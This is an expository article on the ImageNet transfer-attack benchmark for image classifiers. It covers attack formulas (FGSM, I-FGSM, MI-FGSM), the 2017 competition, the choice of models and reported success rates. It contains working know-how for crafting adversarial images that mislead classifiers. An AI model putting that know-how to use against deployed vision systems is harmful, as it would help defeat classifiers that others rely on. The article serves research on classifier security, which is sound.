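# The ImageNet transfer-attack benchmark: models, protocol and reported attack rates

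## What the benchmark measures and how it arose

The ImageNet transfer-attack benchmark is a standard test in research on the security of image classifiers. It measures how often images that an attacker has altered using one classifier also mislead another classifier, which the attacker cannot inspect. ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the classifiers are neural networks that sort each photograph into one of 1,000 categories. Since about 2017, researchers have used the test mainly to compare attacks and sometimes to test defences. The attack success rate is the percentage of altered images that count as fooling the second classifier.

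### Terms and threat model

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier will mislabel it, whether or not the classifier is actually fooled. Goodfellow, who coined the term, explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that if only images that fool the classifier qualified, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and there would be nothing to measure. He would also drop the requirement that the alteration be slight, but the benchmark keeps it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "accordion" for a photograph of a teapot.

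To make such an image, the attacker normally needs access to the inner workings of a classifier, because the standard methods compute gradients through it. This classifier is the substitute model, also called the surrogate or source model. The classifier the attacker wants to fool is the target model, or victim model. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes images on the substitute without querying the target, then applies them to the target. A target model is different from a target label, which only targeted attacks have.

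An image made to fool one network can also fool another. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute this transfer to similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the predicted label changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the boundaries of different large ImageNet networks align well, but that their gradients are at right angles to one another. Transfer is therefore likely enough to be worth attempting, but far from certain. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

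A threat model states what the attacker knows and may do. In this test, the attacker sends nothing to the target while making the images and sees none of its outputs. The competition report calls this setting "black box without probing". Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different degrees of access, so the qualifier matters. In earlier work by Papernot and colleagues, for instance, the attacker queried the target for labels and trained a substitute model on them, which made the substitute behave more like the target.

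The attacker still has one large advantage, because the substitute model is trained on the same ImageNet images as the target. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that recent methods share this assumption with few exceptions, and its benchmark adopts it too. The attacker in this benchmark knows nothing else about the target, including its architecture, its parameters and how it resizes and crops input images.

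### Three attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM

Most attacks in this benchmark extend one of three short procedures. An image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 255, one for each red, green and blue channel of each pixel. Let $y$ be the true label and $J(x,y)$ the substitute's loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the substitute gives the true label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. The attacker tries to maximize the loss without changing any channel of any pixel by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which bounds the $L_\infty$ norm of the change. A budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale equals 16/255 on a 0–1 scale, and papers use both.

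The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, spends the whole budget at once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry. With $\epsilon = 16$, a red value of 120 becomes 136 if raising it increases the loss, and 104 if lowering it does. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains about 268,000 such values, and nearly all of them change by the full 16. This would be the best possible change if the loss were a linear function of the image, but it generally isn't linear over a distance of 16.

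The iterative version (I-FGSM, also called the basic iterative method) therefore takes several smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient after each:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $t$ counts the steps from 0 up to a total of $T$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The function Clip moves any value that differs from the original image by more than $\epsilon$ back to the nearest permitted value.

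If the attacker sets the step size $\alpha$ to $\epsilon/T$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget and $T$ is the number of steps, the image cannot leave the budget and clipping has no effect. For example, ten steps and a budget of 16 give a step size of 1.6. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) contrasts this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM that starts from a random point near the image and does need clipping. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and ran $\min(\epsilon+4,\,1.25\epsilon)$ steps. For a budget of 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than a value moving steadily in one direction needs to reach the edge.

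The third procedure, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, a running memory of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The memory $g$ starts at zero. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries to put every step on the same scale, because the gradient's size varies from step to step. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. With $\mu = 0$ the method is I-FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$, the usual choice, $g$ is the plain sum of all the scaled gradients so far. To make any of the three methods targeted, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

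The table gives untargeted success rates for the three attacks at a budget of 16, with ten steps for the two iterative attacks. The first rows come from the paper that introduced MI-FGSM. The others come from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review that reran many attacks under the same settings.

| Source | Substitute | Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
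|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | itself | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| | Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | itself | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |

I-FGSM almost always fools the substitute (the white-box rate), but it fools every other model less often than single-step FGSM does. Dong and colleagues explain this by analogy with training a network, with the substitute as the training data and the target as the test data. In their account, one large step underfits the substitute, while many greedy steps overfit it and settle on a peculiarity that other networks do not share. Momentum is meant to keep the image from getting stuck at such points. As evidence,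 they measured the angle between successive steps and found that MI-FGSM changes direction less than I-FGSM.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" also briefly mentions a rival explanation for why momentum helps. Steadier steps make the total change to the image larger, and that alone may help. When the step size is $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go the same way, and one that keeps reversing ends up close to where it began. Some of the gain from momentum may therefore come simply from using more of the allowed budget.

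The size of the gain also varies. MI-FGSM beats FGSM by about twenty points when attacks transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, but by fewer than five from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 in the newer figures. Both groups used the same budget and number of steps, but different models, photographs and image sizes.

### Two papers of 2016

Before 2016, researchers had mostly studied transfer on small datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs). Liu and colleagues described their work as the first extensive study on a large dataset with large models. They used five networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and randomly selected 100 validation images from the 2012 ImageNet competition (ILSVRC 2012) that all five classified correctly. Misclassified images were excluded because transfer between two models means little if they already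 mislabel the unaltered photograph. Later versions of the test have kept some form of this filter.

Other parts of their method did not last. They reported the accuracy that the target kept, so a lower number meant a better attack. For targeted attacks, they reported a "matching rate", the share of images to which the target gave the chosen label. They measured the change to an image as a root mean square over all its values. Images that they optimised on ResNet-152 reduced the other four networks to between 11% and 19% accuracy, so the attack fooled them more than 80% of the time. But those images had a root mean square change of about 23. The later convention would have disallowed them, because it lets no value move by more than 16 and the root mean square therefore cannot exceed 16.

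Targeted examples made on a single network almost never caused another network to predict the target label. When the group optimised images against several substitute networks at once (an ensemble), a large share of the targeted examples transferred. Untargeted images made this way almost always transferred. In a results table that Goodfellow reprints, the network left out of the ensemble classified at most 6% of them correctly. The commercial tagging service Clarifai.com also mislabelled some images, although the group did not know its model or training data.

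The other paper, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, was mainly about adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. Its transfer test was a side experiment, but it looks much more like the later benchmark. The test used four Inception models: two copies of Inception v3 that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, a third v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. It used 1,000 random images and a budget of 16 per channel on the 0–255 scale. Kurakin and his co-authors counted transfer only among images that had already fooled the substitute. By that measure, FGSM transferred from one copy of Inception v3 to the other in 56% of cases, I-FGSM in 46%, and an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label in 13%. They concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice against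 an unseen model. MI-FGSM, a year later, was a response to this finding.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017 Google Brain organised a public contest as part of NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted independent teams to attack and defend, because researchers who test a new defence against attacks they chose themselves learn little about attacks they did not think of. The contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers collected photographs that no public dataset had used, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development (the set that later papers call the NIPS 2017 or "ImageNet-compatible" images) and kept 5,000 secret for the final round.

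Teams submitted their attacks and defences as programs. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew a budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255 and passed it to every attack, which had 500 seconds to process the batch. They then brought any image that exceeded the budget back within it. After all the attacks had finished, they ran every defence on every stored image. An attack earned one point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images or, in the targeted track, gave the image the chosen label.

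No attack could query a defence, because the attacks had already produced their images before the defences ran, and each program ran in an isolated container with no outside connection. Teams could learn from their scores in three optional development rounds, but these scores did not show a target's output for individual images.

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. TSAIL, a Tsinghua University team that included Dong and Liao, won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM on an ensemble of networks. Its untargeted entry scored 0.782 on a scale where 1 means fooling every defence on every image, compared with 0.346 for the organisers' FGSM baseline. Against the defence that resisted it best, the winning attack succeeded on only about 14% of images.

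These scores do not measure transfer alone. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won a successor contest, point out in *CAAD 2018* that TSAIL chose its networks largely by guessing which ones the defenders would use. Few adversarially trained models were publicly available and everyone had them, so some hits were in effect white-box hits on a network that attacker and defender shared. In the targeted track, TSAIL observed no transfer at all and won with a score of 0.402 by relying entirely on attacks against the networks it expected defenders to use.

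The contest's time limit also constrained the number of attack steps, which later papers treat as given. TSAIL's untargeted entry used ten steps and took a median of 423 of the 500 seconds allowed. Sharma and colleagues explain that each additional network in the ensemble would have left time for fewer steps. When they tried the same attack under the tighter time limit of the 2018 contest, they had to cut it from ten steps to seven. That contest also doubled the maximum perturbation budget to 32 but otherwise kept nearly the same rules.

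### A setup that others copied

Later papers model their experiments on those in the MI-FGSM paper, which first appeared in October 2017 and which most of them cite as Dong et al. 2018. Dong and colleagues tested seven networks. Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 were trained normally. The other three were ensemble adversarially trained, which means their training included adversarial examples made on other models. The group chose 1,000 images from the ILSVRC 2012 validation set that all seven networks classify correctly, rather than using the competition's photographs. The perturbation budget was 16 over ten steps, giving a step size of 1.6, and the decay factor was 1.0. The group hoped that the attack, rather than this experimental setup, would become a benchmark for testing future defences.

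The settings spread to later papers. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a step size of 1.6 "as per the standard practice". *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) repeats all four numbers. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still describe the same budget, step size and ten steps as common practice, although they combine them with the competition's development images and an almost entirely different set of networks.

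Papers that copy the setup do not always copy it exactly. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Lin, Song and colleagues state that they follow Dong's hyperparameters but give 16 steps of size 1.6. Their algorithm divides the budget by the number of steps, which would make the step size 1.0, so the 16 is probably a mistake for 10. They also replace ResNet-152 with ResNet-101 and describe their images as "almost" correctly classified by all the models. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) shows examples with a budget of 15. The two published accounts of TSAIL's winning entry also differ, with one listing ResNet-152 in the ensemble and the other ResNet-101.

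No organisation maintains or oversees this benchmark. It has no official version or secret test set, and its protocol is a custom that authors are free to depart from. Two groups have tried to standardise it. Li and colleagues built a standard version in 2023 with 5,000 images, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. Three years later, Wang and colleagues found that there was still no standardised framework and proposed their own.

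Anyone who runs the test therefore has to decide its terms again, preferably in this order, because later choices often depend on earlier ones.

1. Models: which networks serve as substitutes and which as targets, and which particular trained weights of each.
2. Images: which photographs to alter, and whether to keep only those that every chosen model classifies correctly. Such a filter presupposes the list of models.
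3. Input preparation: how to resize or crop the altered images before each target receives them.
4. Budget: how far a pixel value may move, and on which scale to state it.
5. Steps: how many the attack takes and how large they are, with the budget already fixed.
6. Scoring: which images go into the denominator, and whether to report the attack's successes or the accuracy that the target keeps.
7. Baselines: which older attacks to run for comparison, and which back-end attack (the basic procedure, such as I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, to which a new component is added) they all share.

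## Choosing the substitute and target models

The list of models comes first in the test because later choices refer to it. Changing the target model can move the reported rate by more than forty points, even with the same attack, photographs, budget and number of steps.

Fully identifying a model requires both its architecture and its checkpoint. The architecture is the network's layers and how they connect. The checkpoint is one set of trained weights for that architecture. The name "ResNet-50" specifies only the architecture.

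Most architectures in the older papers, including the Inception, ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families, are convolutional. They slide small learned filters across the image and build up larger patterns layer by layer. Newer papers add vision transformers such as ViT, DeiT and Swin, which cut the image into patches and compute, at each layer, how much each patch should draw on the others. Attacks often transfer poorly between the two kinds of network.

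### Three customary sets

Researchers have mostly chosen their models from three lists. The table uses the short names common in this literature. Inc-v3 is Inception v3, IncRes-v2 is Inception-ResNet v2, and "ens" marks a network trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Set | Substitutes | Targets | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception set | Inc-v3, Inc-v4, IncRes-v2 and a deep ResNet, singly or together | The same four, plus Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens | Untargeted attacks that change the optimisation or the input |
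| ResNet and DenseNet set | A ResNet or DenseNet, often ResNet-50 | Other ResNets and DenseNets, with some VGG and Inception networks | Skip-gradient, intermediate-level and linear-backpropagation attacks |
| Four-model set | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inc-v3, each in turn | The other three | Targeted attacks |

The Inception set comes from Dong and colleagues. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) and *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) both reuse it but replace ResNet-152 with ResNet-101. The set reflects the models available in 2017. TSAIL's winning entry in that year's contest attacked the same three normally trained Inceptions, a deep ResNet and all three "ens" networks, and the organisers' best baseline defence was IncRes-v2ens. A defence team downloaded that network as a file dated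 18 August 2017, midway through the competition.

The "ens" networks have served as hard targets since the normally trained Inception models became easy to attack. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Inc-v3ens3 was trained on adversarial examples made with two outside networks, and Inc-v3ens4 on examples made with three.

The ResNet and DenseNet set suits attacks that depend on the inside of the substitute. A ResNet consists of residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its own layers:

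$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f(z_i), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} = I + \frac{\partial f(z_i)}{\partial z_i}$$

The identity matrix $I$ is the part of the gradient that flows through the skip connection, bypassing the layers. The skip gradient method (SGM) gives this part more weight relative to the part that flows through the layers. SGM needs a network with skip connections, so Li and colleagues could not run it on VGG-19 in TA-Bench, their standardized version of the benchmark. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) does not need skip connections. It computes the gradient as if some of the network's ReLUs let everything through, and Wang and colleagues describe one form of it for VGG and another for residual blocks.

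Intermediate-level attacks perturb the substitute's representation at a middle layer, which the attacker has to choose for each architecture. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed one such attack in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. They applied it at the end of the second of ResNet-50's main stages, then tested the images on thirteen targets, including ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, a wide ResNet, VGG-19, Inception v3 and four transformers. Other papers use much the same substitute but different targets.

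The four-model set contains one network from each of four convolutional families. Targeted attacks transferred so poorly at first that adding more, harder target models would have revealed little. Using single substitutes, the team FatFingers found the same near-zero rates in the 2017 contest that Liu's group had found a year earlier. Four ordinary networks of different designs are enough to show whether a targeted attack transfers between designs at all.

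Transfer rates still vary widely with the attack and the target model. Wang's group ran targeted attacks for 300 steps with ResNet-50 as the substitute. One of them, SU, produced the chosen label every time on ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 2.8% on Inception v3. Another, the Everywhere attack, succeeded 64.2% of the time on VGG-16, 44.5% on Inception v3 and 0.2% on an adversarially trained network.

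### How far the pair moves the rate

Wang and colleagues tested one batch of altered images on many networks, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of the target. The MI-FGSM images from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time, MobileNet-v2 53.4%, Inception v3 37.4% and ViT only 14.5%. Rates for the other three transformers ranged from 22.5% for PiT to 28.1% for Swin. Changing the target from VGG-16 to ViT lowered the rate by 43 points, while adding momentum to I-FGSM raised the rate on Inception v3 by about twenty points in the same experiments.

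Adding more substitutes of the same kind helps but does not remove the difference. When the group attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together, the rate rose to 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin. These four substitutes were all the convolutional networks in the table, so the rates of over 99% on them were white-box rates and did not measure transfer.

The order of difficulty among target models varies between attacks. ODI, a targeted attack that pastes the image onto random three-dimensional objects before computing gradients, reached the chosen label 21.3% of the time on VGG-16 and 28.9% on Inception v3, whereas MI-FGSM succeeded more often on VGG-16. ODI's highest success rate was 40.2%, on Visformer. Visformer is classed as a transformer but keeps some convolutional layers, which shows why the family name alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

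How a target was trained can matter as much as its design. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, tested his untargeted entry on networks he had left out of his ensemble. Kurakin and colleagues report that, at a budget of 16, it fooled Inception v4 91.69% of the time, Inc-v3ens3 62.76% and Inc-v3ens4 58.11%. Inception v4 was far easier to fool even though the other two, unlike it, share an architecture with one of his substitutes. The attack fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 in the ensemble only 83.73% of the time, even though it could compute gradients on that model.

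These held-out rates need careful interpretation because Huang's seven substitutes included Inception v3 and IncRes-v2, which are close relatives of Inception v4, and two adversarially trained Inceptions, which are close relatives of the hard targets. "Held out" means only that the attack did not use the targets' weights. Dong and colleagues ran a similar test, attacking each of their seven networks in turn with the other six as substitutes. With 20 steps of a variant of MI-FGSM, they fooled the adversarially trained networks about 60% of the time, but the substitutes again always included at least two adversarially trained networks.

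Another contestant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, used an ensemble without such related networks. Images made with his seven normally trained substitutes fooled Inc-v3ens3 38.13% of the time and IncRes-v2ens 23.75%. The drop from about 60% suggests that a good part of the success against hard targets came from including similar networks among the substitutes, though he also used a different attack and different photographs, which could explain some of the drop.

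Recent papers with longer target lists show an even wider spread of attack success rates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) includes results for SIA, an attack that cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently. SIA scores 94.7% on DenseNet-201, 27.7% on the small network ShuffleNetV2, 1.7% on AlexNet and 0.2% on IncRes-v2ens. AlexNet dates from 2012 and is much less accurate than its successors, which suggests that an old, weak classifier is not always an easy target.

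Targets labeled "robust" also differ in how well they resist stronger attacks. In the perturbation-decay paper, Li and colleagues took four networks that others had published as robust and attacked them from an ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of 8. Plain I-FGSM fooled each of them between 9% and 12% of the time. Their stronger attack fooled the robust EfficientNet 50.02% of the time and the robust Inception v3 25.30%, but the robust ResNet-50 only 11.42% and the robust DeiT-S 11.90%. Results on a single robust target could therefore show a large gain or almost none, depending on the target chosen.

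### What convolutional targets hide

For several years, papers tested attacks almost entirely between convolutional networks. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues compared this practice with a broader one. They used ten architectures as both substitutes and targets: five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. They reported the target's accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Every target had classified all the original photographs correctly.

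In one comparison, they ran SGM from ResNet-50 and from ViT-B on top of a strong back-end attack that combines several random changes to the input with a form of momentum. The nine other networks averaged 31.97% accuracy on images made with ResNet-50 and 28.80% on images made with ViT-B. They concluded that transformers generally make better substitutes.

The two averages do not cover quite the same targets, because each substitute was tested on every network except itself. The ResNet-50 average includes attacks on ViT-B, which kept 48.32% accuracy, while the ViT-B average includes attacks on ResNet-50, which kept 30.00%. The table shows the eight targets common to both substitutes, with means calculated from the published figures.

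| Target | Images made on ResNet-50 | Images made on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.72% | 28.32% |
| Inception v3 | 7.92% | 36.40% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.42% | 37.24% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.52% | 33.66% |
| DeiT-B | 47.64% | 28.76% |
| BEiT-B | 36.82% | 15.60% |
| Swin-B | 47.66% | 23.26% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.70% | 25.92% |
| Mean of the eight | 29.9% | 28.6% |

On the same eight targets, ViT-B's advantage shrinks from about three points to about one. ResNet-50 is the better substitute for all four convolutional targets, and ViT-B for the other four. Testing only on VGG-19 and Inception v3 would favor ResNet-50 by 27 points, while testing only on the three transformers would favor ViT-B by more than 21. Which substitute does better on average therefore depends largely on how many targets of each kind the researcher includes.

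ViT-B has an advantage as a substitute that does not depend on the mix of target models. Its worst result in the full comparison left the target with 37.24% accuracy, against 48.32% for ResNet-50, so it is the less risky choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the target. Images made with ViT-B also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy more than images made with ResNet-50 lowered ViT-B's.

The preference for transformers also depends on the attack. With plain I-FGSM, ResNet-50 was the best of the ten substitutes, leaving its targets with an average accuracy of 87.79%, compared with 90.28% for ViT-B. ViT-B moved ahead only with the strong back-end, leaving 32.74% compared with 35.70% for ResNet-50. Inception v3, the usual substitute in the Inception set, was the weakest of the ten with that back-end, at 58.62%.

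The GAPF attack is an even clearer example of the danger of relying on convolutional targets. It trains a generator, a second network that alters a photograph in one pass, and uses the substitute to evaluate the generator's outputs during training. TA-Bench used ResNet-152 as the substitute. The attack left ResNet-50 with 7.22% accuracy, VGG-19 with 6.20% and Inception v3 with 14.56%, but ViT-B with 85.76%.

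On those three older networks, GAPF looks competitive with the strong back-end attack from the same substitute. Their mean accuracy was 9.3% under GAPF and 6.8% under the back-end attack, and GAPF was slightly ahead on VGG-19. Over all ten targets, mean accuracy was 52.91% under GAPF and 31.14% under the back-end attack. Testing only on the older networks would have shown a gap of about 2.5 points instead of nearly 22.

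Wang's group found the same kind of reversal between two untargeted attacks from ResNet-50. P2FA beat BFA on VGG-16, 97.9% to 94.1%, and lost to it on ViT, 43.7% to 52.7%. (How to rank attacks fairly is a larger subject, but no ranking can be more general than its list of targets.)

Convolutional networks differ widely in how well they resist transfer attacks. ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional but borrows some design principles from transformers, kept 59.80% accuracy under GAPF, far more than the older convolutional networks. EfficientNetV2-M kept 47.12%. Adding one ViT to a list of old networks therefore improves it, but a modern convolutional target provides information that neither the ViT nor the old networks can.

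### The same architecture with different weights

An attack may transfer less readily between two checkpoints of one architecture than to a different architecture. In the perturbation-decay paper, Li and colleagues made I-FGSM images on one ResNet-50 and tested them on other models. The images fooled a second ResNet-50 38.20% of the time, DenseNet-121 49.24% and VGG-19 44.98%. They fooled ResNet-152, which differs from the substitute mainly in depth, only 18.88% of the time. All twelve attacks in the paper's comparison fooled DenseNet-121 more often than the second ResNet-50.

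Part of the explanation lies in how the gradient arises. Suppose that $h$ stands for the early layers of a network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then a product of three factors: the derivative of $h$, the weights of the later layers together with a record of which activation units are on or off, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the final scores. For cross-entropy, this last factor is simply

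$$\nabla_{z_g} J = p - y$$

where $z_g$ is the vector of final scores, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities for all classes and $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Two networks with an identical design can disagree about which units are on and about the probabilities, and then their gradients point in different directions.

The group tested this on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. During the attack, they replaced either the substitute's on-off pattern or its last factor with the target's. Both replacements raised the transfer rate markedly. The last factor mattered more in the early steps and the on-off pattern slightly more at the end. They also found that the two networks' gradients drifted further apart as the attack went on, because the image misleads the substitute sooner than the target. The two sets of probabilities then diverge, and the next gradient fits the target less well.

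A different training recipe can have similar effects. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but differ in training. TA-Bench tested them as substitutes with an attack called SE, which treats one transformer as an ensemble of smaller classifiers. The targets' average accuracy under attack was 35.93% with ViT-B as the substitute, 24.70% with BEiT-B and 18.61% with DeiT-B. This 17-point range is wider than many of the gaps between attacks that papers report as progress.

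This matters in practice for the most popular substitute. Many of these papers use the machine-learning library PyTorch, whose image-model package, torchvision, offers an old and a new set of official weights for many architectures. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compares the two versions, labelled v1 and v2, for twenty architectures, including ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The v2 weights give higher accuracy on ImageNet, often because of a better training recipe, with changes such as automatic image augmentation and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label.

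That paper studies how well the networks adapt to new datasets, not adversarial attacks, so it is only indirect evidence of a difference in attack transfer. There is still good reason to expect one, because label smoothing changes the probabilities $p$, which enter the attack's gradient directly, and the TA-Bench figures for the three transformers show that a training recipe can matter a good deal. A paper that uses "the torchvision ResNet-50" should specify v1 or v2, and not compare its rate with one from the other version as if the substitute were the same.

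Google's researchers published the adversarially trained networks in the Inception set for TensorFlow, so anyone who works in PyTorch has to convert the weights or find a converted copy. A correct conversion gives the same network, whereas an Inception v3 trained from scratch in PyTorch is a different checkpoint. The converted version must also scale and pad its inputs as the original did, which a researcher can check by running the same photographs through both and comparing the scores.

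Pixel scaling needs particular care because an error silently changes the perturbation budget. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran into this problem in TensorFlow. Some of its networks accept pixel values from 0 to 255 and rescale them internally, but for MobileNet the user must first rescale them to the range from −1 to 1. A change of 1 on the second scale is equivalent to a change of about 128 on the first. They added a rescaling layer to every network that lacked one, so that a budget of 16 allowed the same size of change for all of them.

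### Robust models as substitutes

The benchmark first used adversarially trained networks as targets, but an attacker can also use one as the substitute. Awad and colleagues studied this in a December 2025 paper. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and used existing TensorFlow weights for the normally trained versions. The transfer test used four small architectures as substitutes (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight large ones as targets, each with both kinds of training.

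The attack was MIG with a budget of 16. MIG resembles MI-FGSM but replaces the gradient at each step with an average of gradients along a path from a black image to the current one. Each cell in the table gives the targets' accuracy on 2,000 altered photographs, averaged over 32 pairs of networks.

| Substitutes | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 32.88% | 48.09% |
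| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust substitutes did better than ordinary ones against both kinds of target. The gain was modest against normally trained networks and very large against robust ones, even after accounting for the more than a third of unaltered photographs that the robust targets already misclassified. Adversarial training protected a network against images made on ordinary substitutes but gave little protection against images made on another adversarially trained network.

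The group's explanation is that robust networks rely on features that many networks share. For a photograph of an ostrich, they traced which pixels most influenced the robust and normal versions of DenseNet-121. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, and the normal version on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disturbs the bird's shape should then transfer to more networks than one that disturbs a texture only one network uses. This is plausible, but a few such pictures are only weak evidence for it.

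Against normally trained targets, the robust version of a substitute did better than the ordinary version in 27 of the 32 pairs. Most of the five exceptions paired models from the same family: attacks from the ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for the robust version, and the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-Tiny also did better against larger models in their own families. When the substitute and target are similar enough, they probably share peculiarities, and an attack gains by exploiting them.

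This may help explain an older, contrary result. In Berdibekov's experiments, which Kurakin and colleagues include in the competition report, adversarial examples crafted on an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks fooled the held-out Inception v4 only 21.88% of the time, compared with 80.63% for examples crafted on seven normally trained networks. The ensembles differ in size, but examples crafted on a single normally trained Inception v3 succeeded 42.50% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the four adversarially trained networks.

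Inception v4 is closely related to Inception v3, and ordinary substitutes also did well on such pairs in the newer study. The robust networks also differed. Awad's group trained theirs with free adversarial training, which updates the attack on each batch of images several times while the network learns, but they used a budget of only 2. According to the competition report, earlier adversarial training often taught networks to mask their gradients, which made the gradients less useful to an attacker but hardly moved the decision boundaries. Such a network would make a poor substitute. Berdibekov's test also appears to have used only 160 photographs, since every percentage in his table is a multiple of 1/160.

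The strength of the attack also matters. TA-Bench includes a method called RFA, which uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the substitute. With plain I-FGSM, it cut the targets' average accuracy from 87.79% to 47.49%. With the strong back-end, the targets' average accuracy was 35.70% with the ordinary ResNet-50 as substitute and 43.00% with the robust one, so robust training made the substitute worse. Perhaps the random changes to the input already steer the attack away from the peculiarities of an ordinary network, so a robust substitute adds less. The December 2025 result holds for one attack of moderate strength and does not show that robust networks are the best substitutes in general.

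### Keeping the old models or replacing them

The reason to use the old sets is that nearly a decade of papers report rates on Inception v3 and its relatives, and a new attack tested on none of these networks can't be compared directly with those results. Even comparisons on the old sets can be inexact, because two papers that both list "Res-101" may have used different weights, and the ResNet in the Inception set has changed from 152 layers to 101.

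A drawback of the old sets is that some of their targets no longer separate good attacks from very good ones. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* reports an average success rate above 98.6% for images made on the four normally trained networks of the Inception set together. Its results cover seven networks, four of which are the substitutes, but even so they leave little room to measure an improvement.

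In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues also argue that an engineer can build an image classifier with any published architecture, so an attacker who does not know which one was chosen needs images that work on all of them. Similarly, the attacker has no reason to keep using old substitutes if a newer network does better. This seems a good argument for more variety, but it does not justify dropping the old networks altogether, since an engineer may choose one of those too.

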